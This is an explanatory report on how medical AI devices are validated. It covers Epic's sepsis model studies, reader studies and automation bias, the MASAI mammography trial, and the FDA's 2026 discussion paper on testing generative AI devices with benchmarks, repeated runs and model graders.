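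The method assumes that patients who drop out have the same risk as those who stay, which is wrong if people leave because they are getting worse. Counting deaths from other causes as dropouts overestimates the risk, since someone who has died can't have the event later. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compares models designed for this problem. In the Framingham data, the two best reached a net benefit of about 0.020 for five-year predictions, equivalent to finding 20 more patients per 1,000 with no additional unnecessary treatment. In two of the other data sets, the models were of limited use for decisions.

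### Measured quantities

When a device measures a quantity such as the heart's ejection fraction, the maker compares its values with those from an accepted method. Correlation is a poor test of agreement, because a device that always reads 10 points too high correlates perfectly with the correct values. Chen et al. and the FDA draft list several better methods.

A Bland–Altman plot shows the difference between the two methods' measurements for each patient against the average of the two. Suppose the device's ejection fraction readings are 2 percentage points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. About 95% of differences then lie within 2 ± 1.96 × 7.1, or from −12 to 16 points. Clinicians have to judge whether these limits of agreement are narrow enough. The limits are probably too wide if treatment depends on whether the ejection fraction is above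 or below 40%. The plot can also show whether the differences grow with the size of the measurement.

Deming regression fits a line while allowing for random error in both the device and the reference method. Ordinary regression treats the reference as exact, which can make a good device look faulty. If patients' true values have a variance of 100 and each method adds random error with a variance of 25, ordinary regression gives a slope of 100/125, or 0.8, as if the device understated differences between patients. Deming regression gives the correct slope of 1, provided the analyst knows the ratio of the two error variances.

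The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. The root mean squared error gives large errors more weight. For errors of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 points, the mean absolute error is 4 and the root mean squared error is 5.7. If all five errors were 4 points, both measures would be 4. Reporting both helps reveal occasional large errors.

### How many patients to include

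Early advice was to validate a risk model on at least 100 to 200 patients with the condition, or without it if that group is smaller. Van Calster and colleagues note that more specific sample size calculations now exist, and that comparing the calibration of different models often takes more data.

One hundred cases may be too few to estimate the observed-to-expected ratio precisely. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √((1 − prevalence)/cases), which is 0.095 with 100 cases at 10% prevalence. For a ratio of 1, the 95% confidence interval would then run from 0.83 to 1.20, so the model could be underestimating or overestimating risk by nearly a fifth. Narrowing the interval to between 0.91 and 1.10 takes 360 cases, or 3,600 screened patients. Estimating the AUC takes fewer cases, since 100 among 1,000 patients are enough to estimate an AUC of 0.90 to within about 0.04.

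A widely used method by Riley and colleagues sets a target precision for each measure. They also suggest checking how much the calibration curve is likely to vary at the chosen sample size. Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead calculate how much net benefit a study of a given size is expected to add by improving the decision about whether to use the model. Many validation studies are still too small, according to *powerROC* (2025), although the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline recommends that researchers justify their sample size.

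### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. A 2021 study found that the model had an AUC of only 0.63. A later meta-analysis of Epic's models found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, TechTarget reported.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation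 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Tufts Medicine.

| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Visits with sepsis | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Tuned on local patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUC per visit | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Positive predictive value at about 60% sensitivity | 13% to 26% | 20% | 14.5% |
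| AUC per prediction (time window) | 0.75 to 0.86 (4 hours) | 0.84 (8 hours) | 0.62 (8 hours) |

Discrimination per visit is clearly better than in the first version, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients at Wong's four health systems. But the AUC depends on the reference standard. At Mass General Brigham, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis.

The sepsis score can't be used as a probability. Dutta and colleagues found relatively poor calibration and warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5 percentage points, larger than the average risk of 2.9%. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems needed a cut-off of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital can't simply copy another's cut-off.

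The model had a net benefit only at low thresholds. At a cut-off of 9, it flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a positive predictive value of 11.4%. Net benefit is positive only when the positive predictive value exceeds the decision threshold, so this cut-off suits only hospitals that would accept about eight false alarms for each true one.

The hospital may get even more false alarms than that, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. A per-visit analysis uses only the highest score from each visit. Tuttle and colleagues took that score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead tested how well the score at each hour predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alarms rose from 6 to 24 for each true one. The other two studies found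 a smaller drop. Local tuning may explain part of the difference, and so may Tuttle and colleagues' method of calculating the AUC separately for each hour and averaging the results.

Some patients have no reliable score. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

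## Testing the device together with its users

The measures so far apply to a device's output alone. When a device advises a clinician, the patient's care depends on what the clinician decides after seeing the output, and the device's accuracy is a poor guide to that decision. Suppose the maker of the retinal device also sells a version that shows its score to an eye specialist, who then decides about referral. If the device and the specialist miss the same patients, the advice adds nothing, however high the device's sensitivity. A less sensitive device could be more useful if it detects patients specialists tend to overlook.

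### Which study regulators want

A standalone study compares the device's output with the reference standard, while a reader study tests clinicians (the readers) with and without the device. The choice depends mainly on how much the device leaves to the clinician:

| What the device does | Usual main evidence |
|---|---|
| Gives a result without a clinician's review | Standalone study |
| Moves urgent scans up the queue (triage) | Standalone accuracy, and evidence that clinicians see urgent scans sooner |
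| Marks or assesses findings for a clinician | Reader study, with a standalone study alongside |
| Updates a detection aid already on the market | Standalone comparison with the old version, if the marks are similar |

According to the FDA draft, reader studies typically provide the primary evidence for aids in medical imaging. Chen and colleagues write that makers often use a reader study "instead of" a standalone study. The FDA's 2022 guidance on submissions for computer-assisted detection, software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images, recommends a standalone assessment in every case. This is better than relying on a reader study alone, because attentive readers can compensate for a device's weaknesses during a study and so hide them.

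The law requires this testing for some devices. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a companion guidance on reader studies, cites 21 CFR 892.2070, under which makers of medical image analysers must show that the device improves readers' performance. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, the FDA required both kinds of evidence for DeepView, which assesses burns.

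Triage software changes when a clinician looks at a scan, so its regulation requires different evidence. *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, on FindLaw, mentions the algorithm's accuracy and "triage effectiveness", such as a shorter time to review. MammoSightAI, which prioritises mammograms, had a standalone study of 1,019 cases. Innolitics reports an AUC of 0.963 (95% confidence interval 0.948 to 0.977) and a criterion of above 0.95. The estimate meets the criterion but the lower confidence limit doesn't, so the result would fall just short of the stricter kind of test that the FDA draft describes.

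A maker that updates its own detection aid may avoid a new reader study if it tests both versions on the same data. The new version has to improve sensitivity without adding false positives, reduce false positives without losing sensitivity, or have a better free-response ROC curve. Its marks must also be reasonably consistent with the old version's in location and extent. The FDA adds this condition because two devices with the same sensitivity and false positive rate may mark different structures, and clinicians may respond differently to them.

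### Running a reader study

The usual design is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians read many cases under at least two conditions. Following the FDA guidance, the maker of the retinal aid could proceed like this:

1. Statisticians fix the protocol, including the endpoint and the numbers of readers and cases. The control is normally the same clinicians without the device. For an aid meant to act as a second reader, it can also be two clinicians reading each case.
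2. The maker collects cases that played no part in development. It may add extra diseased or difficult cases, but it should not select them by how well the device handles them.
3. The maker recruits readers who resemble the future users in training and experience. None of them may also sit on the panel that sets the reference standard.
4. Readers practise with the device and the rating scale on cases from outside the test set.
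5. Every reader reads every case under both conditions, in random order. This "fully crossed" design has the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases.
6. For each case, readers first make the decision they would make in practice, such as "refer". They then rate their suspicion, for example from 0 to 100. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give an ROC curve.

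The FDA recommends including a summary of the ROC curve, such as the AUC, in the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints. Sensitivity alone could mislead, because a device that only makes readers more willing to call a case positive raises sensitivity and lowers specificity without improving the AUC.

The reading order should match the intended use. If clinicians will consult the device only after forming an opinion, the study can be sequential, with each reader judging a case, seeing the device's output and judging again. This removes most of the random variation between a reader's two judgments. But the second judgment also benefits from extra time, and readers who know that help is coming may make less effort at first. To discourage this, the maker can withhold the device's output for randomly chosen cases and tell readers which ones only after their first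 judgment.

If the output is on screen from the start, a cross-over design fits better. Readers see half the cases with the device and half without it, then swap conditions in a later session. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks between sessions, called a washout period, so that readers forget the images. Differences between the sessions cancel out on average, but using separate sessions adds random variation.

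### Why readers and cases both count as samples

Suppose five specialists read photographs of the same 100 diseased patients, with and without the retinal aid. They also read photographs of healthy patients, which the table omits.

| Reader | Sensitivity without the device | Sensitivity with the device | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% | +14 |
| 2 | 74% | 85% | +11 |
| 3 | 80% | 84% | +4 |
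| 4 | 86% | 87% | +1 |
| 5 | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| Average | 80% | 85% | +5 |

Each condition has 500 readings of diseased patients. An analyst who treats them all as independent gets a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 9.7 points for the gain and concludes that the device helps.

This is wrong because the readings are related. A faint haemorrhage is hard for all five specialists, and a specialist who trusts the device will trust it in many cases. The maker wants to know how other specialists will do with other patients, so the analysis has to allow for the luck of drawing these five readers and these 100 patients. With *r* readers and *c* diseased patients, the variance of the average gain is

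V(reader)/*r* + V(case)/*c* + V(rest)/(*r* × *c*)

The three variances measure how much the gain differs between readers, how much it differs between patients, and the remaining variation. Suppose they are 44.5, 625 and 1,400, in squared percentage points. The variance of the average gain is then 8.9 + 6.25 + 2.8, or about 18, and the standard error is 4.2 points. The interval, widened because the variation is estimated from only five readers, is roughly −4.5 to 14.5 points. It includes zero, so the study hasn't shown that the device helps.

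The formula also shows what a larger study would gain:

| Readers | Diseased patients | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 400 | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 points |

With five readers, the standard error can't fall below 3.0 points, no matter how many patients the maker adds. The choice of readers matters as much as their number. A study with only readers 1, 2 and 3 would have found a gain of almost 10 points, while one with only readers 3, 4 and 5 would have found no gain.

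### A lung study

Synapse Lung Nodule AI marks nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on chest CT scans. Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* describes the reader study behind the software's recent clearance. Fifteen radiologists read 300 scans, 100 with nodules and 200 without, from three regions of the United States. Their average AUC rose from 0.768 without the software to 0.835 with it. A stricter version of the measure, which gives credit only if the reader also points to the right place, rose from 0.723 to 0.800. Both gains were statistically significant.

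The software's standalone sensitivity was 78.3% (71.0% to 84.8%), with 0.76 false positives per scan. It misses about a fifth of nodules, and a radiologist who treated an unmarked scan as clear would miss them too. The rise in AUC shows that the radiologists did better overall, but it doesn't measure how they did on the scans where the software was wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when one's own judgment would have been better. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested it on 27 radiologists, who rated each mammogram on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They were shown suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, which were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

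| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped readers a lot when the advice was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those mammograms right. It made little difference when the advice was right. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, probably more often than with a device on the market, so the total harm in practice would be smaller. A reader study can still show an average gain when the device causes errors in a minority of cases. Makers should therefore also report readers' results separately for the cases the device got right and those it got wrong.

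A model's advice can also be nearly useless. In the knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues, the model's help made little difference on the clear images, probably because it was no more accurate on them than the students were without it.

On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt four types of radiology software from premarket review, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The AI company Harrison.ai had petitioned for the conditional exemption, arguing partly that radiologists readily detect changes that affect safety. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition may not be known before the software's output leads to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The mammography experiment supports the FDA's position.

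### Objections to reader studies

Critics object that the case sets include far too many patients with disease. Readers who notice this may become more suspicious than they are at work, which the FDA calls context bias. Defenders reply that a realistic mix is often impractical. If 5 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, each reader would have to read 20,000 examinations to see 100 cancers. The extra suspicion affects readings both with and without the device, so much of its effect cancels out when the two are compared.

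It may not cancel completely, because enrichment also changes how often the device's marks are right. In the Synapse study, if each affected scan had one nodule, about one mark in four was on a real nodule. In a clinic where 5% of scans had a nodule, the share would be about one in twenty, and radiologists might start to ignore the marks.

Difficult cases can also exaggerate the benefit. In a reader study of RevealAI-Lung, which helps radiologists judge whether a lung nodule is malignant, the average AUC rose from 0.538 without the software to 0.719 with it, according to Innolitics. That gain is very large, but the radiologists had been close to guessing without the software. If they do much better than that in ordinary practice, the software has less room to help. The FDA accepts that difficult cases can inflate the effect, but still encourages their use because they show how a device performs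 in important subgroups and allow smaller studies.

Readers also know that no patient depends on their answers, so they may work less carefully than usual. They may also have more time to examine each mark than they would in a busy clinic. These differences affect both conditions, though not necessarily equally. Better design can't remove this problem, but a maker can largely prevent the mismatch between readers and eventual users by recruiting readers from several hospitals and levels of experience. Results from fifteen specialists at one teaching hospital would be weak evidence of how general radiologists elsewhere would perform.

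### The MASAI trial

An outcome trial tests the device in actual care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national breast screening programme to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

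The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
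| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's non-inferiority margin allowed an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The trial does not support AusDoc's headline that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a sizeable fall and a small rise.

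The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But sensitivity here is the share of diagnosed cancers that screening found, so it rises with every extra cancer screening finds. The published rates imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may grow so slowly that they would never have done harm. Longer follow-up would help distinguish these possibilities.

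A reader study could not have produced these results. Reader studies use cases whose answers are already known, whereas MASAI followed women after a normal result to count the cancers that everyone had missed. The radiologists in MASAI also knew that their decisions affected patients, and the trial measured how much reading work the hospitals saved. However, it tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of sending fewer mammograms to a second radiologist. Because it compared AI with double reading, it also doesn't show what AI would add where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Few makers could run a trial of this size before selling a device.

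### Whether users understand the output

Human factors validation tests whether the intended users can operate the device and interpret its output without making mistakes that could cause serious harm. The FDA draft calls for it when a device involves a critical task, meaning one that could seriously harm someone if the user does it wrongly or not at all. For other devices, a manufacturer may use a similar usability test to show that its instructions or training reduce a risk.

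In such a test of the autonomous retinal device, clinic staff might receive an "ungradable" result and have to say what the patient should do next. If several of them send the patient home, they have taken "ungradable" to mean "no disease", and the maker has to change the wording or the staff training. A standalone study wouldn't reveal this mistake because it assesses only the device's output. A reader study of the specialist's version might show disappointing performance without showing that users had misread the screen.

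According to the draft, AI devices are prone to such errors because users often can't check the basis of a recommendation. The risk is greater when users have little training in interpreting model outputs or must act urgently. A coloured overlay that explains an output by showing which parts of an image influenced the model can increase a user's confidence, but the FDA warns that a badly designed one can significantly mislead. The maker therefore has to test such explanations with users too.

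## Validating devices that generate free text

The devices described so far output a label, a score or a mark on an image. A generative model produces new content, such as text, and usually accepts whatever the user types. Suppose the maker of the retinal device plans an eye assistant for primary care. A nurse types in a patient's complaint, and the assistant replies with the most likely diagnosis and how soon the patient should see a specialist. The assistant runs on a large language model, a foundation model trained on text, which the maker rents from another company.

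The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, issued on 18 August 2026, discusses how the agency might evaluate devices that generate free text. It is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency states that the paper proposes no policy change, sets no expectations for evidence and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, says formal policy could be months or years away. It notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

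### Training data the maker has never seen

The maker of the eye assistant doesn't have a list of the training cases, so it can't carry out the first four steps of a training data audit. It may also know little about the model's architecture, limitations and updates, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains.

The FDA's idea is a master file for foundation models, in which a model's developer would voluntarily submit confidential information to the agency. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The file might cover the origin of the training data, known failures, results by subgroup and a commitment to announce updates. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to the way a capsule manufacturer can tell the FDA what its gel contains without telling the drug company.

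A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to show that its product works. The file would also help the FDA more than the maker, who has to collect the test cases. An FDA reviewer could see that the model was trained on data from few patients of a certain kind, but the maker might never find out. Model developers may not take part at all, and the FDA asks what would make the files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

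### Test questions the model may have learned

Developers often test language models on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with agreed answers. If the questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose the eye assistant answers 80% of unfamiliar questions correctly and 98% of those it has memorised. If it has memorised 30% of a benchmark, it scores 85.4%, and nobody can tell from the score alone that 5.4 points come from memory.

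When the maker doesn't have the training data to search, it can write new cases of similar difficulty and see whether the device scores lower on them. It should keep these cases unpublished. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks whether independent organisations could hold such test sets.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports two other weaknesses of public benchmarks that the FDA names. One is saturation, when most models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. The other is that benchmarks represent clinical practice poorly. An exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, but a real patient may not mention a key symptom.

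### Eight correct answers out of ten

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness, but rewording the question may still change the answer, and a model that sometimes got a question wrong may then get it wrong every time.

Suppose a nurse describes a 58-year-old with sudden flashes of light, new floaters and a shadow at the edge of vision. These are signs of retinal detachment, which needs same-day attention. The team submits the same text ten times, each time in a new conversation. Eight answers give retinal detachment as the most likely diagnosis and two give migraine.

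The estimated chance of a correct diagnosis for this case is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 94%. If the true figure is 80%, two nurses who type the same text will get one right and one wrong answer 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The maker could have the assistant run three times and report the majority diagnosis, which would be right about 90% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy for a case the model usually gets wrong. If each run has a 30% chance of being correct, the majority is right only 22% of the time.

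Average accuracy doesn't show which kind of case is common. These two invented assistants each answer 100 cases ten times:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always right on 80 cases, always wrong on 20 | 80% chance of being right on every case |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Cases right in all ten runs | 80 | About 11 |
| Cases right in at least one run | 80 | 100 |
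| Accuracy with a majority vote of three | 80% | 90% |

A test with one run per case can't distinguish A from B, and a maker that reported the best of ten runs could claim 100% for B. Running 100 cases ten times each also doesn't produce 1,000 independent results, so the confidence interval has to treat the case as the unit, just as it has to treat the patient as the unit when there are several photographs of one patient.

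Next, the team tests reworded versions of the case, after a clinician has checked that each contains the same facts. The device might answer the detachment case correctly 8 times out of 10 with the nurse's note, 8 with the symptoms in another order, 9 with the abbreviations written out and 3 with the patient's own words. In the regulators' terms, rerunning identical text measures repeatability, and changing the wording measures one form of reproducibility. If wording made no difference, a gap as large as 8 versus 3 would still appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the team needs to repeat the comparison on many cases before it attributes the gap to the patient's wording.

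### Grading free text

Two good answers can be worded very differently, so the manufacturer can't score them by matching text. To assess the diagnosis, clinicians can record the condition and level of urgency given in each answer, then calculate sensitivity and specificity for a category such as "needs care today". To assess the rest of the answer, they need a rubric, a list of criteria written before anyone sees the output.

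Suppose the rubric for the detachment case has ten criteria worth one point each. An answer that meets nine of them but recommends an appointment next month scores 90%, and the patient may lose sight in the affected eye. The maker should therefore count dangerous errors separately and set a limit for them in advance. The rubric also has to penalise hallucinations, which are plausible but invented statements. Otherwise, an answer that meets every criterion but reports an allergy the patient doesn't have would get full marks.

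Clinicians may disagree about the best answer. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician in practice. A device could match the median clinician and still fall well short of a panel that has time to confer. According to WSGR, the FDA also raises the possibility of comparing the device with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist review or no review.

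Scoring ten runs of several wordings for hundreds of cases takes more clinicians' time than most makers can pay for, so many would like a second language model to do it. The FDA's paper does not rule this out. The agency would want any grader, whether a person or a model, to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the device's model. Innolitics, which sells such testing services, suggests having people label 1,000 reports and a model grade the remaining 9,000.

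Model graders have known biases. They tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to text from their own model family, and the order of the answers can affect the result when they compare two. A grader may also make the same medical errors as the device. Suppose clinicians would accept 80% of the assistant's answers, and the grader accepts 98% of those and 30% of the rest. The grader would then accept about 84% of all answers.

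| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 7,840 | 600 | 8,440 |
| Grader rejects | 160 | 1,400 | 1,560 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The grader agrees with the clinicians on 92.4% of answers, but it passes 600 bad answers and overestimates the assistant's accuracy at 84.4%. The maker can correct this estimate if it knows, from a sample that clinicians also graded, how often the grader accepts good answers (98%) and bad answers (30%): (0.844 − 0.30)/(0.98 − 0.30) = 0.80. The correction fails if these rates change, for example because a new version of the assistant makes subtler mistakes.

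If clinicians judge 95% of answers acceptable, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with them 95% of the time, so the maker should also report how many of the unacceptable answers the grader rejects.

### Assessing a device like a clinician

Even with reliable grading, the maker has to decide which questions to ask. Software testing has traditionally used a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that, for generative devices, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

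Medical schools can't test doctors on every patient they will meet either, so they test a set of skills and then supervise the new doctor's work. The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" loosely modelled on this, with benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation. The maker would test the final device as users will see it. A good score for the underlying language model would not be enough, because the maker's instructions, data sources and safeguards also affect the answers.

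The FDA lists ten elements for benchmarking in four groups. The examples in the last column are for the eye assistant:

| Group | What the tests would cover | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | Symptoms that get worse over several messages |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | A vague complaint that calls for a question about vision loss |
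| Generalisability | Stability across runs and wordings, results by subgroup | The same complaint from people with different dialects |
| Agentic skills, for devices that carry out tasks | Planning, noticing errors in other software, stopping for human approval | A booking system that returns the wrong patient's record |

Refusing too often would count as a failure, as would sending everyone to the emergency department.

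The FDA describes five methods of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour. The maker could run the device on past patients' records, run it in a clinic with its output hidden from staff (shadow deployment), have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases, or carry out a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz's more serious criticism is that the FDA doesn't explain how a maker should derive its acceptance criteria. The eye assistant might score 92% on emergencies, but the FDA gives no basis for deciding whether that is enough. The agency also asks the public how to choose sample sizes.

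The amount of evidence would depend on risk, which the FDA would judge by two factors. The first is whether the device gives information, directs the user's action, acts under a clinician's supervision or acts alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics reproduces some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk, even though the device takes no action itself. A device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat is lower-risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

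The FDA would look at the substance of an answer, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make specific advice less directive. It would also consider how a conversation might develop, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't specified what evidence it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to existing device risk classes.

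### Uncertainty before marketing

The most disputed idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if the maker monitors the device closely after launch. Innolitics supports this because a premarket study tests one version of the device on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that premarket studies can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet, though its own clients have an interest in avoiding that expense.

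The case for monitoring is strong where errors are minor and someone will notice them, but weak for the eye assistant, because a patient wrongly told that flashes of light are migraine may go blind before the maker reviews the conversation. Lenz doubts that much will change. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after launch to answer some questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it in place of data collected before launch.

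By the time of RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper had received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, writing for industry, objects to the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This is closer to the FDA's position than the objection suggests, since the ten elements include such tasks and the maker would choose among them according to the intended use. The Chamber has a stronger case when it asks for objective criteria for placing a device on the two axes. Without them, two reviewers could rate the same device differently, and makers might design products to stay just inside a lower category.

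Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that clinicians' organisations want device developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. A clinic can't run thousands of test conversations. But a device developer that rents its model can't fully examine it either, so this argument also supports placing some duties on the company that built the model.

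Patient advocates and researchers have focused on what happens after launch and outside the FDA's reach. The policy director of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illness, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. She said vendors are responsible for keeping their products working but don't always do so.

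Some of these disagreements are older than the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

### Devices authorised so far

Makers of these devices have almost no precedent to follow. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the paper's release that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. Innolitics, however, reports that on 23 December 2025 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to an UpDoc product that includes a language model with a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as generative. Innolitics describes the product as conversational for the user but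 run by a fixed protocol, so makers can learn little from its clearance about the evidence needed for a device that writes its own diagnoses.

Several products have a breakthrough designation, which gives a maker more contact with the FDA during development but doesn't authorise the product's sale. They include tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice.

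A pilot with gradually loosening supervision could also provide clinical confirmation. For example, if an AI prescribes acne creams, a physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

The first stage can rule out only frequent errors. If the physician finds no serious mistake in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 such patients it could still be about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, but for the eye assistant it would mean six dangerous answers per 1,000 patients. The physician also sees the AI's choice before approving it and may accept a poor one because of automation bias. A stricter design would have the physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice and then compare the two.

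## Testing again at a new site or after a change

A validation applies to one version of a device, tested on certain patients with certain equipment. Its results may not hold when a new hospital starts using the device, when the patients or equipment at an existing site change, or when the maker releases an updated model.

### A new hospital

A CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets European Union requirements. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, warns that the mark does not necessarily mean an AI system will perform well on an organisation's own patients, equipment and examination protocols. FDA authorisation has the same limit. For example, IDx-DR passed its American trial but rejected far more patients' images at the German diabetes hospital than it had in the trial.

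The directorate therefore advises organisations to test AI systems on their own data. They can do less if an institution with similar patients, identical equipment and comparable protocols has already validated the system. They should do more if the system is highly autonomous. A clinic that is buying the retinal device could run an acceptance test like this:

1. The clinic compares its patients, cameras and staff with those in the maker's study, and decides in advance which results would stop the purchase.
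2. It takes stored photographs of recently screened patients in sequence, including the poor ones. An eye specialist grades them without seeing the device's output.
3. It runs the device silently for several weeks. Staff photograph patients as usual, but nobody treating them sees the output. The clinic learns how often the device rejects a photograph and whether the software works with its computers.
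4. It checks whether the cut-off gives the expected sensitivity and share of referrals.

The last step matters most for devices with an adjustable cut-off, such as Epic's sepsis model, which needed very different cut-offs at different health systems. A hospital that chooses its own cut-off should choose it using one part of its sample and test it on the rest. The retinal device's cut-off is fixed, so a clinic that finds it unsuitable should contact the maker.

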